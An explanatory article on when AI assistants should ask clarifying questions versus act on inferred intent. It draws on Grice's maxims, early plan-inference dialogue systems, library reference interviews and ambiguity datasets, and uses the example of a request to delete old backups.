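# Asking Clarifying Questions or Acting on Inferred Intent in AI Assistants

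## Incomplete requests and the ways an assistant can respond

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them or carries them out. Users often leave out details that seem obvious to them, or ask for one step when they care about its result. The assistant can then ask a clarifying question or act on a guess. The user's *intent* is what they want to achieve by making a request, whether or not the words express it. The *inferred intent* is the assistant's guess at it, based on the words, the context and the user's past behaviour. Philosophers of language and builders of early dialogue programs worked on this problem in the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary still comes from their ideas.

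Take an office worker whose assistant has access to the company's files. The worker types: "Delete the old backups on the shared drive."

A colleague of ten years might simply do it, but anyone else would find a lot unclear. "Old" has no cutoff, so it could mean a month or three years. It could also mean backups of the *old accounting system*, however recent the files, which makes the request ambiguous as well as short of detail. The drive is shared, so some of the backups may belong to people who don't know about the request. Some may be the last surviving copy of something. The worker also gives no reason, and may be short of space, tidying up, or following a lawyer's advice to stop keeping customer records. The reason affects which files should go. If the worker needs space, deleting the three largest files might be enough. If the worker is following a lawyer's advice, every file with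 customer records has to go, regardless of size, including copies elsewhere.

### What the assistant can do

Suppose the drive is nearly full and has a folder of forty backups, the earliest from 2021 and the latest from last week.

The assistant can take the request literally by deleting the old backups, reporting that they are gone, and doing nothing more. The counterpart in conversation is a *literal answer*, a reply to the literal question and nothing else. But the request doesn't specify how old a backup must be to be deleted, so any assistant that carries it out, even literally, has to guess a cutoff.

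The assistant can also report more than the worker asked for. After deleting the files, it might add that the drive is still nearly full because a folder of video recordings takes up most of the space. The early literature's term for this is *overanswering*, which is not meant as a criticism. But some extra information is useful mainly before the assistant acts, such as the fact that five of the files belong to the accounting department.

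Alternatively, the assistant can infer the goal and act on it. It concludes that the worker wants free space, deletes the three largest backups and leaves the other thirty-seven alone. It might also go beyond the request and delete the video recordings. If the guess is right, the worker gets the result without having to explain the goal. If the worker asked because of the lawyer, the customer records are still in the small files, and a report that space has been freed gives the worker no reason to check.

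With a *stated assumption*, the assistant still guesses, but it tells the user its guess as it proceeds: "I'm treating anything more than a year old as old, and leaving other people's files alone." The worker can then object, but this helps only if they do so before the files are deleted or while the files are still in a recycle bin.

The assistant can find some of the missing information itself. It can read the files' dates and owners, search the company's cloud storage for second copies, and check whether someone has left a note in the folder about how long to keep things. The worker only has to wait briefly. But the assistant will not find the reason for the request if only the worker knows it.

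Finally, the assistant can ask, "Should everything from before this year go, including accounting's files?" A short reply may settle the matter, though the worker has to stop to give it. A *permission prompt* looks similar, but it seeks approval for an action the assistant has already chosen. For example, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Cowork, an assistant for office work from the company that develops the Claude models, will not permanently delete a file until the user selects "Allow". Such a prompt does not clarify what the user is trying to achieve, and a worker who approves the deletion of 31 files may never learn what the assistant took "old" to mean.

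An assistant can combine these responses. A sensible colleague would probably look through the drive first, then ask only about what they couldn't work out from it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI systems hold back when they should, includes a request similar to the backup one: "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe. The test treats asking which the user intends, or presenting options for each reading, as appropriate, and acting on one reading without acknowledging the others as a failure. An assistant that states its assumption ("I take this to mean archiving") and then archives everything fits neither description very well.

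### Grice's maxims

The best-known account of what people expect from a cooperative partner in conversation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who first gave it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observed that talk is normally a joint effort with a purpose that both sides recognise, at least roughly. He proposed that each participant expects the other to contribute what that purpose requires at the stage the conversation has reached, and he called this the *cooperative principle*. Under it he placed maxims in four categories:

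- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more than that.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief and orderly.

The maxims explain how people convey more than they say. A driver beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver can infer that it is open, or at least may be. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an *implicature*. The office worker relies on the same habit when leaving out the cutoff, presumably expecting the hearer to be able to supply it.

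Grice had stated his maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, but he thought this too narrow and wanted them to cover directing other people's actions as well. He gave examples that involve no talk. Someone mending a car who needs four screws wants the helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone baking a cake who needs sugar does not want salt. By that standard, an assistant that deletes forty backups when the user wanted thirty deleted has done more than was needed.

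Grice was less sure about the rule against giving too much information. He wrote that saying too much might only waste time, although it can also confuse the hearer by raising side issues, and he suspected that the maxim of relevance already covered the problem. Even if his doubt is justified for conversation, it does not apply to deleting files, because an unneeded deletion can lose the file, while an unneeded sentence takes only a moment to read.

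The maxims can also clash. Two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives, hoping to visit if the detour is not too long. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than the questioner needs, but the speaker does not know the town, and naming one would break the maxim of Quality. An assistant facing the backup request is in much the same position, because it lacks the knowledge to do the complete job. Grice's speaker gives the information he has without hiding that it is incomplete. But the essay gives no rule for when a hearer should stop working out what was meant and ask.

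### Working out the plan behind the words

Computer scientists turned Grice's idea of a shared purpose into a procedure. In *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (1978), Perrault, Allen and Cohen treated an utterance as a step in a plan. In problem-solving research, a plan is a sequence of actions, each with preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. A person with a goal looks for an action that would achieve it, then for ways to meet that action's preconditions. In *plan inference*, the hearer reasons in the other direction, from the utterance to the speaker's goal. For example, someone asks, "Where's the nearest service station?" and gets the reply "It's closed." The person replying has inferred that the asker wants to use the station and has noticed the obstacle. Replying only "Two blocks east" would answer the question but mislead the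 asker into thinking the station was open.

Two years later, Perrault and Allen set out rules for the inference in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*. Under one rule, a person who wants to perform an action plausibly wants its effects. Under another, a person who wants some condition to hold plausibly wants to perform an action that requires it. For example, a customer in a shop asks, "Where are the steaks?" Knowing where they are is a precondition of fetching them, and the effect of fetching them is having them. So the clerk infers that the customer wants steaks, adopts that goal, and replies, "How many do you want?"

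Several rules can apply at once, and none guarantees a true conclusion, so Perrault and Allen rated the candidate plans. A plan gets a lower rating if its preconditions are currently false, or if its effects already hold, since there would be no need to carry it out. Where one step could lead to several incompatible goals, they split the rating among those goals.

The backup request likewise has several possible goals, since deleting the files would free space, shorten a cluttered folder and get rid of old records. The goal of freeing space gets a lower rating if the drive is half empty, because the space is already there. It keeps its rating if the drive is nearly full, though the explanation involving the lawyer remains possible.

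Plan inference can also lead to an action that nobody requested. Perrault and Allen noted that the clerk might offer to get the steaks even if the customer had meant to pick them out in person. In the earlier paper, a helpful hearer closes the window on hearing "It's cold here", even if the speaker meant only to remark on the temperature, though closing a window unasked hardly matters.

The program that Allen built on these rules acted as an information clerk at a railway station, where people ask about a small range of things, chiefly catching trains and meeting them. Requests about a shared drive can have a much wider range of goals. Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982), in *Beyond question answering*, held that users expect question-answering systems to respond to goals and plans they have not stated. *Inferring Domain Plans In Question-Answering* identified another weakness in the existing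 systems, which assumed that the person asking and the system answering held identical beliefs about the actions in question. An office worker might ask an assistant to delete files, believing that they will go to a recycle bin. If the drive has no recycle bin, the assistant's action will differ from the one the worker planned.

### Chatbots and agents

Today's assistants are built on language models rather than hand-written rules of this kind. A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Its developers train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and the result is a *language-model assistant* such as ChatGPT or Claude. It can infer unstated goals across far more subjects than trains. But it keeps no explicit list of rated candidate plans, so nobody can directly look up how strongly it favoured "wants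 free space" over "wants the records gone".

A plain chatbot returns only text. Given the backup request, it can explain how to find old files or write a command to remove them, but the worker has to do the deleting. An *agent* can carry out the task itself. The OECD post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach particular goals.

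In a typical language-model agent, the developer gives the model a description of each available tool, such as one that lists a folder or one that deletes a file. When the model's output names a tool and its inputs, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model may then call another tool, and this repeats until it writes a closing message to the user. Anthropic sorts the tools in Cowork into read tools, which give access to content, and write tools, which change something. The assistant can look for the missing fact using only read tools, but it needs a write tool to delete a backup.

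A single product can now be both a chatbot and an agent. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), which accompanied the launch of the company's office assistant in January 2026, explained that, unlike in a regular conversation, the user gives Claude access to a folder, where it can read, edit and create files. The later product page, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, says that every conversation starts as a chat and gains these abilities when a task needs them. A user can therefore ask a question about backups or order their deletion in the same message box.

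Research on clarifying questions needs someone to answer them, and recruiting people is slow. Many experiments therefore use a *simulated user*, a second language model that is given the full intent ("free up space, keep accounting's files") and instructed to answer the assistant's questions as a person would. This method is cheap and repeatable, but it assumes that users know from the start exactly what they want. The office worker may not have thought about accounting's files until asked.

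### Why acting raises the stakes

When a chatbot guesses wrong, the user reads an unhelpful answer and can rephrase the request before the mistake has consequences. When an assistant acts on its guess, the user loses that chance to check unless someone builds it back in. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), agents pose heightened risks partly because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. Anthropic told Cowork's first users that Claude can delete local files if instructed to and might misinterpret their instructions, so they should give very clear guidance on such things. In one user report in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive.

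A wrong guess may also harm people who took no part in the conversation, such as the accounting department. An agent bases later actions on its earlier guesses. For example, if it treats the nightly backups as clutter, it may then switch off the job that makes them.

The user is not always available to answer a clarifying question. Cowork, for example, can run scheduled tasks while the user is away from the computer, and any question that comes up then waits until the user returns. Anthropic advises against scheduling actions that are difficult to undo.

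Tools can also reduce the need for questions, because an agent can look up much of what a chatbot would have to ask. Before deleting files from the shared drive, it can check their dates, their owners and whether other copies exist. It probably can't look up the reason for the request, and that reason determines which files should be deleted.

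## What a request can leave open: ambiguity, missing details and undecided goals

The office worker who wants the old backups deleted has left several things open, and asking would settle only some of them. The worker can say at once whether to keep accounting's files, but may never have thought about how many months make a backup "old". A simple test is whether the user has an answer ready, meaning they can give it without first finding something out or making up their mind. Whether the answer would change what the assistant does is a separate question.

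### Five kinds of gap

An *ambiguous request* can be read in two or more distinct ways. "Book a flight to Portland" could mean the city in Oregon or the one in Maine. If the user is in Boston, Oregon is slightly more likely, since they would probably drive to Maine. The user almost certainly knows which city they mean and can say so in one word, though they may not have noticed the second reading.

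A question can have many good answers without being ambiguous. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi is right for the country and Atlanta for the US state. "Where is the Colosseum?" is unambiguous because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct under the same interpretation, so an assistant would waste the user's time by asking whether they want the city or the country.

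A user who asks an ambiguous question may not be able to say which meaning they intended. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "When did the US leave the gold standard?" The answer could be 1933, when the government suspended domestic convertibility into gold; 1968, when the law stopped requiring gold reserves behind the currency; or 1971, when President Nixon ended international convertibility. A historian would know which event they meant, but a student who didn't know it happened in stages could not choose until somebody explained them, and that explanation would give the student most of the answer.

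An *underspecified request* has one reading but leaves out details needed to carry it out well. "Order lunch for Thursday's meeting" is clear, but the caterer needs to know how many people are coming and what they can't eat. The organiser probably knows the number but may not know who is allergic to nuts, and would then have to ask other people before answering the assistant's question.

A vague standard is harder to make precise because the user may have no exact value in mind. "Make this a bit shorter" gives a direction but no amount. Most users asked how many words to cut from a 1,200-word report would have to invent a number, though they could judge a 1,000-word version as soon as they read it. Some users do have a limit, such as a 900-word maximum on an application form. They could state it if asked "Is there a limit you have to meet?", and everyone else could say no.

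Sometimes the user hasn't decided on a goal. Someone who types "Plan a week off for me in May" may not know whether they want rest, company or a change of scenery. They can probably give a budget, but if the assistant asks for a destination, it is asking them to make the decision they wanted help with.

Finally, a request can be clear and complete but ask for something that won't achieve the user's goal. Suppose the office worker wants the backups deleted because their laptop is full. The shared drive is on a company server, so deleting files there frees no space on the laptop. If the assistant asks which backups to delete, the worker can readily answer "everything before 2024", but the deletion would still be pointless. The worker could answer "What do you need the space for?" just as quickly, and that answer would expose the mistake. A ready answer therefore doesn't show that the assistant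 asked the right question. Requests like this often rest on a false belief, in this case about where the files are stored.

### When the user has no answer ready

Reference librarians dealt with undecided users long before software did. In 1968 Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, described how a need for information turns into a question. He drew on taped interviews, each an hour or more long, with specialist librarians whose clients were mostly motivated and critical people. He distinguished four levels:

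- The *visceral need* is a vague dissatisfaction, which the person probably can't put into words.
- The *conscious need* is a description in the person's mind of something they are unsure about. Spoken aloud, it tends to ramble.
- The *formalized need* is a reasoned statement of the question in concrete terms.
- The *compromised need* is the question as the person finally presents it, recast to suit what they expect the library's files to deliver.

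Taylor regarded these as points on a continuum. People who don't know the librarian well tend to start with the compromised need, which can sound very definite. One person asked for a copy of *Aviation Week*, and the inquiry grew into a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Another wanted to check whether a certain place existed and turned out to need information on rat repellents. A librarian who answered only the opening request would have had no sign that anything was wrong. So a precise request is weak evidence that the person has a settled goal.

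Taylor thought librarians should work back with the person from the compromised need to the formalized one, and perhaps to the conscious one, before planning a search. He observed that people who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it, and most of his interviewees thought the reason was critical to a successful search. An assistant can also ask for the reason. A user who can't answer "Where would you like to go?" may be able to answer "What do you want the week off for?"

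People can also recognise what they want, or rule out what they don't, before they can describe it. One of Taylor's librarians recalled a client interested in "contact terminals". The librarian suggested the spring type and then the soldered type, and the client rejected both before explaining that he meant wrapped ones. Librarians also ran a brief search partway through the conversation and asked whether the results were roughly right.

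Taylor relied on librarians' memories and acknowledged that nobody had quantitative data on these conversations. Librarians probably remember the cases where a plain request hid something else more readily, but many people who ask for a magazine want the magazine. One interviewee recommended "eternal suspicion" of what people ask for. An assistant that followed this advice would question users even when they wanted exactly what they had asked for.

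In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) criticized search systems for relying on users to specify what they need. These systems looked for the document that most closely matched the user's request. But a document sets out what its author knows, while a request comes from someone with a gap in their knowledge. Belkin and colleagues called this gap an *anomalous state of knowledge* and argued that users generally can't specify what would resolve it. They proposed that a system should instead ask users to describe the problem they face, then work out what information might help.

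They interviewed users in this way and analysed which words occurred near each other in their statements. Of 35 subjects, only two had problems for which ordinary matching seemed appropriate. The researchers made this judgement intuitively, as part of a design study, and claimed only that a system built on their approach was feasible. They also expected the user's view of the problem to shift with each exchange. If so, an assistant planning the week in May can't treat the first reply as final. It might do better to sketch two quite different weeks and see what the user objects to. Oddy had already built a search program, THOMAS, that worked in a similar way. Its users wrote no query, and the program adjusted its model of their interests based on their reactions to the documents it showed them.

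In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers and selected those where the researcher rephrased the question after seeing a report. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version of the question added information missing from the first. Wen and colleagues treat this as information the researchers had left out. But in some cases the researchers may have worked out what they wanted only by reading the first report, so they could not yet have answered a clarifying question at the start.

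Simulated users with a fixed intent rarely run into this difficulty. In the experiments in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user with the gold standard question might be assigned 1971 as its intended meaning and, unlike the student, could say so immediately. The paper describes a common approach in which an assistant keeps asking questions until its uncertainty about the user's intent falls below a threshold. That approach assumes the user has already settled on an intent. If the user is undecided, the assistant may mistake their first passing idea for a decision and stop asking.

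### Gaps that a question to the user should not fill

Wen and colleagues point out that an agent has to decide whether it can resolve an uncertainty by further work in its environment, as with the dates and owners of the backups, or needs more information from the user. If the user's calendar contains a conference in Portland, Maine, an assistant with access to the calendar doesn't need to ask about the flight. Likewise, an assistant fixing a failing program should run it to see where it fails. Asking the user would be wrong even if they knew the answer, because it hands back part of the work they delegated, and their memory is likely to be less reliable than the files.

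Facts in the user's mind are not always separate from facts in the world, because people leave evidence of what they want. The calendar entry is a fact in a file and also evidence of a plan, though the plan may have changed since the user wrote it down. If the user cut the last three reports by about a tenth, an assistant can reasonably infer what they mean by "a bit shorter", but it can't infer from those cuts whether they want to spend a week in May alone.

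A language model may also lack the information needed to answer a question. Suppose a user asks when two countries signed a treaty, and the model gives 1951, 1952 and 1954 on successive attempts. Asking the user which year they mean would be useless, because they don't know the year either. The assistant should look the date up or admit that it is unsure.

A model's lack of knowledge is easy to mistake for ambiguity in the question when only its answers are visible. Many detection methods have a model answer a question several times and treat widely varying answers as a sign of ambiguity. Lee and colleagues explain two ways this fails. Invented answers can vary widely even when the question has only one meaning. A model that has learned only one of several possible meanings gives the same answer each time, so the method misses a real ambiguity.

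Their own detector compares the candidate answers in pairs and estimates whether each pair is contradictory. A single invented answer tends to contradict all the others, while a true ambiguity produces contradictions across the whole set. The researchers trained the detector to ignore a false answer planted among the candidates. They then tested it on factual questions without supporting documents and scored it by F1, which combines how many ambiguous questions a method catches with how often the questions it flags are really ambiguous. With the language model Qwen2.5-14B, the detector scored 61 out of 100, compared with 51 for its best competitor. That is a clear improvement, but even this specialized tool still makes many mistakes. It also relies on the model to generate the candidate answers, so it can't detect a conflict with a reading the model has never encountered.

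### How common ambiguity is in ordinary questions

The best-known estimate comes from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), which used 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Earlier researchers had matched these questions to answers in Wikipedia, assuming that each had only one. For *AmbigQA*, crowd workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When they found several, they rewrote the question with minimal changes so that each version had only one answer. For the development and test sets, two workers handled each question and another checked their results.

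More than half of the questions in those two parts had more than one answer. In the training part, where one worker handled each question and nobody checked the work, the figure was 47%, probably because one person misses readings that others find. In a sample of 100 questions, 23% involved an unclear reference to a person or thing, as in the Portland example, and 39% left open which event they were about. For example, someone asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its cinema release on 16 November. The wording doesn't reveal this ambiguity, so a reader would have to look into the film's release to discover it.

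Ambiguity that shows in the wording seems much rarer. Lee and colleagues filtered a log of 10.4 million web searches for broken or incomplete questions such as "what is the" and "who sings this". The filter flagged about 124,000. The researchers checked 6,336 of these by hand and found that 1,511 were ambiguous. If that rate holds for the rest, such questions make up about 0.3% of the log. An assistant that asks only when a request looks odd would therefore miss most of the ambiguity the crowd workers found.

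The "more than half" figure depends on what counts as a different answer. Min and colleagues' dataset lists "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous because the answer could be a peak, a state or a country. Lee and colleagues' definition makes it unambiguous because all three describe the same place. They rechecked 1,679 questions from the dataset and changed 206 labels from ambiguous to unambiguous, and 15 the other way. Judging from their totals, about 600 of these questions were originally labelled ambiguous, so roughly a third of those lost the label. If the same held throughout the dataset, the share of ambiguous questions would fall from about half to about a third. This is a rough projection, because the sample excluded questions whose answers change over time and the researchers did the relabelling themselves. Two of them independently labelled 150 questions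 and agreed on 88%.

*CondAmbigQA*, the source of the gold standard example, is a later re-annotation of 2,000 questions from the same collection. For each answer, Li and colleagues recorded the *condition* under which it is correct, such as "if leaving means the end of international convertibility". GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, drafted the conditions from Wikipedia passages, and human annotators reviewed them and returned those that needed more work. The drafts were satisfactory without changes in 40% of cases, and in 85% after two further rounds. The dataset can't provide a new estimate of how common ambiguity is, because the team kept only questions that GPT-4o had judged ambiguous in a way that mattered. The conditions also come from documents rather than from the people who typed the searches. Wikipedia supports three dates for the end of the gold standard, but nobody could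 ask the searcher which one they meant, or whether they knew there was a choice.

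## Answering without asking: literal answers, fuller answers and stated assumptions

When the user has left the screen, or a question would cause more trouble than it saves, an assistant has to decide how much to include in its answer without asking what the user meant.

### The station clerk

A literal answer is enough for many questions. Someone who asks how many days October has needs only "thirty-one". But a literal answer fails when the user asks about something other than what they want.

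Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), work through a case at a station information booth. A passenger asks, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" The literal answer is "Yes." The clerk in their example replies "Yes, at 3:15", and they reconstruct the reasoning as follows:

1. Taken literally, the passenger wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
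2. A person who wants to know whether something is true plausibly wants it to be true. So the passenger wants the clerk to know the time.
3. Knowing the time is a precondition of telling it to somebody. So the passenger wants the clerk to tell them.
4. The effect of telling is that the passenger knows the time. So that is what the passenger is after.

The clerk then looks through this plan for *obstacles*, meaning goals that the passenger can't easily achieve without help. The passenger doesn't know the time or whether the clerk knows it, and the reply removes both obstacles.

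The same reasoning can lead the clerk to give more than the departure time. Someone who asks when a train leaves probably plans to catch it, which requires being at the right gate. If nothing suggests that the passenger knows the gate, the clerk treats this as another obstacle and gives the gate too.

Allen and Perrault note that the second step could lead to the opposite conclusion, because people also ask whether something is true when they hope it is false. They also describe a parent who leaves a child at the station and asks, "Do you know when the train leaves?" The parent wants the reassurance of a yes. Adding the time would do no harm, and would even prove that the child knows it.

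The difference between the two readings matters when the clerk can't give the time. If the passenger asked a plain yes-or-no question, any extra information is a favour, so the clerk can simply answer the question. If the passenger was asking for the time and expected the clerk to see that, the clerk owes a reason for not giving it.

### Adding details when the goal is unknown

The clerk can guess well because people visit an information booth for only a few reasons. A system with no information about why the user is asking needs another way to choose what to add. *Over-Answering Yes-No Questions* (Wahlster, Marburger and colleagues, 1983) describes one that was built into HAM-ANS, a German-language dialogue system. When a user asked a yes-or-no question to find out who, where or which, the system tried to anticipate the obvious follow-up question and answer it in advance.

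In one of its applications, HAM-ANS answered questions about roughly 14 seconds of traffic at a street intersection from a caller who knew the place but couldn't see it. When the caller asked whether a station wagon had driven off, the system replied that one had, on Schlueterstreet. Asked whether one of the cars was blue, it replied that two of them were "kind of blue". When the caller asked whether a yellow car and a green station wagon had turned off first, it gave a separate answer for each vehicle.

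An answer could always include more details than the listener wants. Marburger and Wahlster's *Case Role Filling as a Side Effect of Visual Search* gives the example "Are you going to travel this summer?" A natural reply is "Yes, to Sicily." "Yes, by plane" is just as true and just as long, but it is odd unless the speaker knows something particular about the person asking.

For verbs of movement, their rule was to add the details that the system had to establish to check that the movement took place. To confirm that a bus stopped, the system must find where it stopped, but not why. So it answers "The bus, on Hartungstreet" and leaves out that the driver stepped on the brake. To confirm that a bus turned off, the system must find the street the bus left and the one it entered, so it gives both. If the question already includes the location, a plain "Yes" is enough.

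Overanswering takes little work under this rule, because the system never searches for additional details. Similarly, an agent today that lists a folder to find old backups also gets the owners' names and can report them. But the rule selects details by how the system found the answer, not by why the user asked. An insurance investigator, for example, would care a great deal about why the bus stopped. Every added detail also makes the reply harder to take in, and Wahlster and colleagues had the system weigh informativeness against simplicity.

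### Answers that are true but mislead

A bare answer can follow Grice's maxim of Quality, which requires saying only what is true, and still leave the hearer with a false belief. *Preventing False Inferences* (Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, 1984) therefore applies a stricter version of the maxim, which Joshi had proposed in earlier work. Under this version, if speakers plan to say something that may imply what they believe to be false, they must add information to block that inference.

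Their simplest example is the question "Is Sam an associate professor?" He is, but he doesn't have tenure. A hearer who knows that most associate professors have tenure, and is told only "Yes," will conclude that Sam has it too. They are applying a *default rule*, which lets people assume that a case is ordinary unless they have a reason to think otherwise. The respondent can foresee this and answers, "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure."

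In a longer example, a student asks near the end of term, "Can I drop CIS577?" The deadline has passed, so the direct answer is no. Before answering, the adviser infers that the student is probably doing badly in the course and wants to get into a better position. The adviser also knows that students expect advisers to mention any other way out they know of, so a student who hears only "No" will conclude that there isn't one. The adviser sees that this conclusion would be false, because the student can take an "incomplete" and get more time to finish the work. So the adviser says no and mentions the incomplete.

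What the adviser should add depends on the facts. *Living Up to Expectations*, the companion paper by Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, describes a case in which the student can still drop the course, but the record will show a withdrawal while failing. The adviser should then explain how to drop it and add that the student will still fail. If nothing can help, the adviser should say so, since a bare "no" leaves the student wondering whether the adviser considered any alternatives.

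An omission doesn't always mislead. Joshi and colleagues compare the adviser with Allen's station program, which volunteered information that travellers needed. A clerk who doesn't mention a departure time is unhelpful, but passengers won't conclude that the train isn't running. People draw conclusions from silence when they believe the speaker would know the fact and would mention it if it were true. Users who think of an assistant as an expert probably believe this about it on many subjects, so its omissions would mislead them more than a stranger's would.

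No speaker can foresee every false conclusion, so Joshi and colleagues have the respondent check only the facts it has already brought into focus to work out the direct answer. The adviser has to look up the rules on dropping courses anyway, and would notice a nearby rule about incompletes. Joshi and colleagues admitted that they still needed to define this set of facts more precisely. The limit suits a program that takes its facts from a database, because a designer can see which ones it consulted. It is much harder to apply to a language model.

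The adviser's extra sentence also depends on a guess about the student. Joshi and colleagues distinguish a *stated goal*, which the user would achieve directly by using the information, from the *intended goal* behind it. In an example close to the office worker's request, a user asks how to delete all but the last version of a file, and the intended goal is to bring their storage under a quota. Archiving other files or moving some into another person's directory would also serve that goal. A system can suggest these alternatives only if it has identified the goal correctly, which Joshi and colleagues assume it has.

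### What the extra information costs

Fuller answers are attractive because one reply can serve several possible goals without the user having to explain theirs. Someone catching a train and someone seeing off a friend can both use the gate number, so the clerk can give it without asking why they want to know about the train.

The user still has to read or listen to the added information. People also look for a reason why a speaker mentioned something. After "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure", the hearer may suspect that Sam's job is at risk, even though the respondent only wanted to prevent a mistake.

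A wrong guess about the user's plan can make the added information useless. Joshi and colleagues list a problem case in which someone asks whether they can buy a $50,000 savings bond and is told that they can, but that other investments are just as secure and pay more. This advice would help an investor but not a trustee whose instructions permit only savings bonds. A less confident trustee might also start to doubt the choice of savings bonds, which was not theirs to make.

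For years researchers designed cooperative answers of this kind but did little to test whether people did better with them. In *Evaluating Response Strategies in a Web-Based Spoken Dialogue Agent* (1998), Litman, Pan and Walker compared literal and cooperative versions of TOOT, a telephone service for train timetables. Twelve colleagues made four calls each, with six people using each version. The literal version reported only the trains that matched the request and read long lists out three at a time. The cooperative version offered the trains closest to the request when nothing matched. When many trains matched, it gave the earliest and the latest and let the caller hear the rest or narrow the search.

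In one task, callers looked for a Sunday train from Philadelphia to Chicago as close as possible to 10:30 in the morning. The literal version reported that there were none around that time, which could suggest that no trains ran on Sunday. The cooperative version also listed trains at 9:28 and 11:45. All six of its callers believed they had completed the task, compared with half of those using the literal version. They also asked for help about twice per call, while the other group never did.

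In another task, the literal version did better. Seven trains matched the request, and the right one was third on the list. Callers to the literal version heard it straight away, but the cooperative version's summary left it out. On a scale of how closely the details each caller ended up with matched the correct ones, the literal group averaged 100% and the cooperative group 65%.

Neither version did better overall, as Litman and colleagues had expected, because they had written the tasks to favour each version in turn. They noted that they would have predicted the opposite result for the second task if the right train had been last on the list. The experiment therefore can't show which style is better in general, but it does show that a response designed to be cooperative can fail because of what it leaves out. The cooperative version did worse on the second task because it gave callers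 a shorter selection based on a guess about what they would find useful. Call length didn't differ measurably in any task, though with six people in each group only a large difference would have been detectable.

One can also object to fuller answers in principle, because under Grice's maxim of Quantity speakers should not give more information than the exchange requires. The person asked whether Sam was an associate professor, so mentioning tenure gives more information than they asked for. If every speaker added whatever might help, hearers could no longer tell which details mattered.

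Part of the reply is that the purpose of the exchange determines how much information it requires, and the wording of the question is only a clue to that purpose. Another part is that the two maxims may not have equal weight. In a passage that the linguist Gunlogson quotes, written some twenty years after his lectures, Grice said that Quality is more than one rule among several and that false information is not a contribution at all. If so, it seems reasonable to accept a few surplus words to keep someone from believing something false. This goes beyond Grice, who was writing about what speakers contribute, while Joshi's revised maxim also covers what hearers conclude.

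*Preventing False Inferences* gives the example of a new user of a mail program who has read all their messages and asks how to get out. "Press return" would be a true answer, but the user would take it for the general method and get stuck the next time they tried it with messages left to read. So the reply explains that return works because the user has read everything, and adds that typing QUIT always works. Joshi and colleagues justify the explanation by the revised Quality maxim and the advice about QUIT by Quantity, since someone teaching a beginner has to tell them what they need to know.

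This defence doesn't cover additions like "To Sicily". It doesn't prevent a false belief, and a person who was only making conversation doesn't need it. The objection to such additions has force whenever the guess about the user's interest is weak.

### Several answers, or one answer with its assumption

An assistant that sees two readings of a question can answer both. If asked for the capital of Georgia, it can say that Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta is the capital of the US state. This adds a few words but makes a clarifying question unnecessary. It works here because there are few readings and the answers are short. If a request has three independent ambiguities with two possibilities each, a complete reply has to cover eight combinations, and the user has to search for the one that applies. The method also requires the assistant to know every reading.

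A *conditional answer* gives more than one answer and says when each applies. Asked when the US left the gold standard, an assistant might reply, "If you mean when Americans could no longer exchange dollars for gold at home, that was 1933. If you mean when foreign governments no longer could, that was 1971." A student who didn't know that it happened in stages can learn the difference from this reply and then choose. Conditional answers can therefore help users who would be confused by a clarifying question.

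The user must be able to check the condition, though. "Set it to 180 degrees if yours is a convection oven and 200 if not" helps only people who know what a convection oven is. Changing the condition to "if it has a fan" would make the answer useful to nearly everyone.

Neither method works well for actions. An assistant can draft two versions of a letter and let the user pick, but deleting old backups under both meanings of "old" would remove more files than either meaning calls for.

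When the answers are long or the question has many possible readings, the assistant can pick the most likely reading and tell the user which one it picked. *Living Up to Expectations* contains an early argument for stating such an assumption. In its example, a driver asks how to get to Marsh Creek on the Expressway, and the respondent first says that Route 30 is faster and shorter, then gives directions for Route 30. Joshi and colleagues observe that without that opening, the driver could mistake these directions for the Expressway route. The opening also lets a driver who has to pick somebody up along the Expressway reject the suggestion before setting off.

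A stated assumption is useful only if the user reads it, can tell if it is wrong, and still has time to correct it. This is often easy in a chat, where correcting a short answer takes one message, but harder in a ten-page report that mentions its assumption on page six. An assistant can also state so many assumptions that nobody reads them, so it makes sense to state only the ones that would change the answer if they were wrong, near the top and in words the user would use. For example, a user can easily reject "I've assumed you want flights from Boston", but "I've made standard assumptions about your itinerary" doesn't tell them what was assumed.

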